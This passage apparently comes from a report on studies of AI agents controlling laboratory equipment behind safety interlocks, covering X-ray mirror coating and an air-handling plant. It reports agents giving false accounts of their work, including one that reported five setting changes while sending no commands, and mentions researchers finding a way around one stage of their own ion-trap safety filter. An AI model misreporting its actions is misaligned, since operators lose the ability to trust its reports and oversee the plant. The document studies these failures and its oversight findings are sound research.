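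The coating machine had stronger separation between its parts. The agent's access key let it submit recipes but not operate devices directly, and the interlocks that stopped an operator's commands also stopped the agent's. A separate controller ran the vacuum system, which the agent's computer could monitor but not command. The agent also could not access the files holding the measurements used to score it.

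The agent's task was to make X-ray mirrors from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The first two mirrors were about 20 per cent too thick because the laboratory's record of the carbon coating rate was wrong. After the agent received measurements of those mirrors, its next two attempts were off by 2.26 and 0.79 per cent, within the 3 per cent threshold the researchers had set in advance.

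Every safety check had passed for the recipe used on the two failed mirrors, for a complete run with no glass in the holder, and for a base layer that came out a third thinner than intended. Penkov and colleagues explain that their safety system protects the machine and has no model of the film. Inspection and X-ray measurements revealed all three problems.

They also describe a hazard in relying on an emergency stop. The command to abort a run returns as soon as the software accepts it, but the shutdown takes about 30 seconds. An agent that treats the reply as confirmation that the machine has shut down could act while it is still unsafe. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper lists 16 faults found during the work, including several in that software.

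In the air-handling plant, Joo and Kim told the agents what temperature or humidity to reach, but not which setting they could change or how far. The agents found this out from refusals. Over 14 runs they sent 61 commands to the safety program, which refused 25:

- 15 tried to change a setting that was not allowed in that run.
- 9 would have exceeded the limit on total change.
- 1 was too large a step.

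The agents reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs. Most of the refused attempts were reasonable. In 11 cases the agent asked to change the temperature of the chilled water, which, according to the plant's notes, should be adjusted together with the air temperature.

An agent can safely learn a limit from refusals here because the program blocks the command before anything happens. Each refusal also shows the agent exactly where the limit is. One agent kept requesting more change after reaching the limit on total change, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

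The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs they reported changes they had never made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes to a setting. An operator who needs to know how close a plant is to its limits should therefore use the safety program's log and the sensors, not the agent's account.

These runs lasted from a few minutes to most of a day, so they can't show whether staff would relax the limits after months of inconvenient refusals. None of the four projects reports a deliberate attempt to get past its limits, and Penkov and colleagues say explicitly that they made no such attempt on their own system. They cite one group that did, on equipment that traps and controls single ions. Those researchers ran 1,932 attack scripts against their own safety filter and found a way around one of its stages.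 The same filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a separate test, so a filter that doesn't obstruct normal work can still have a gap.
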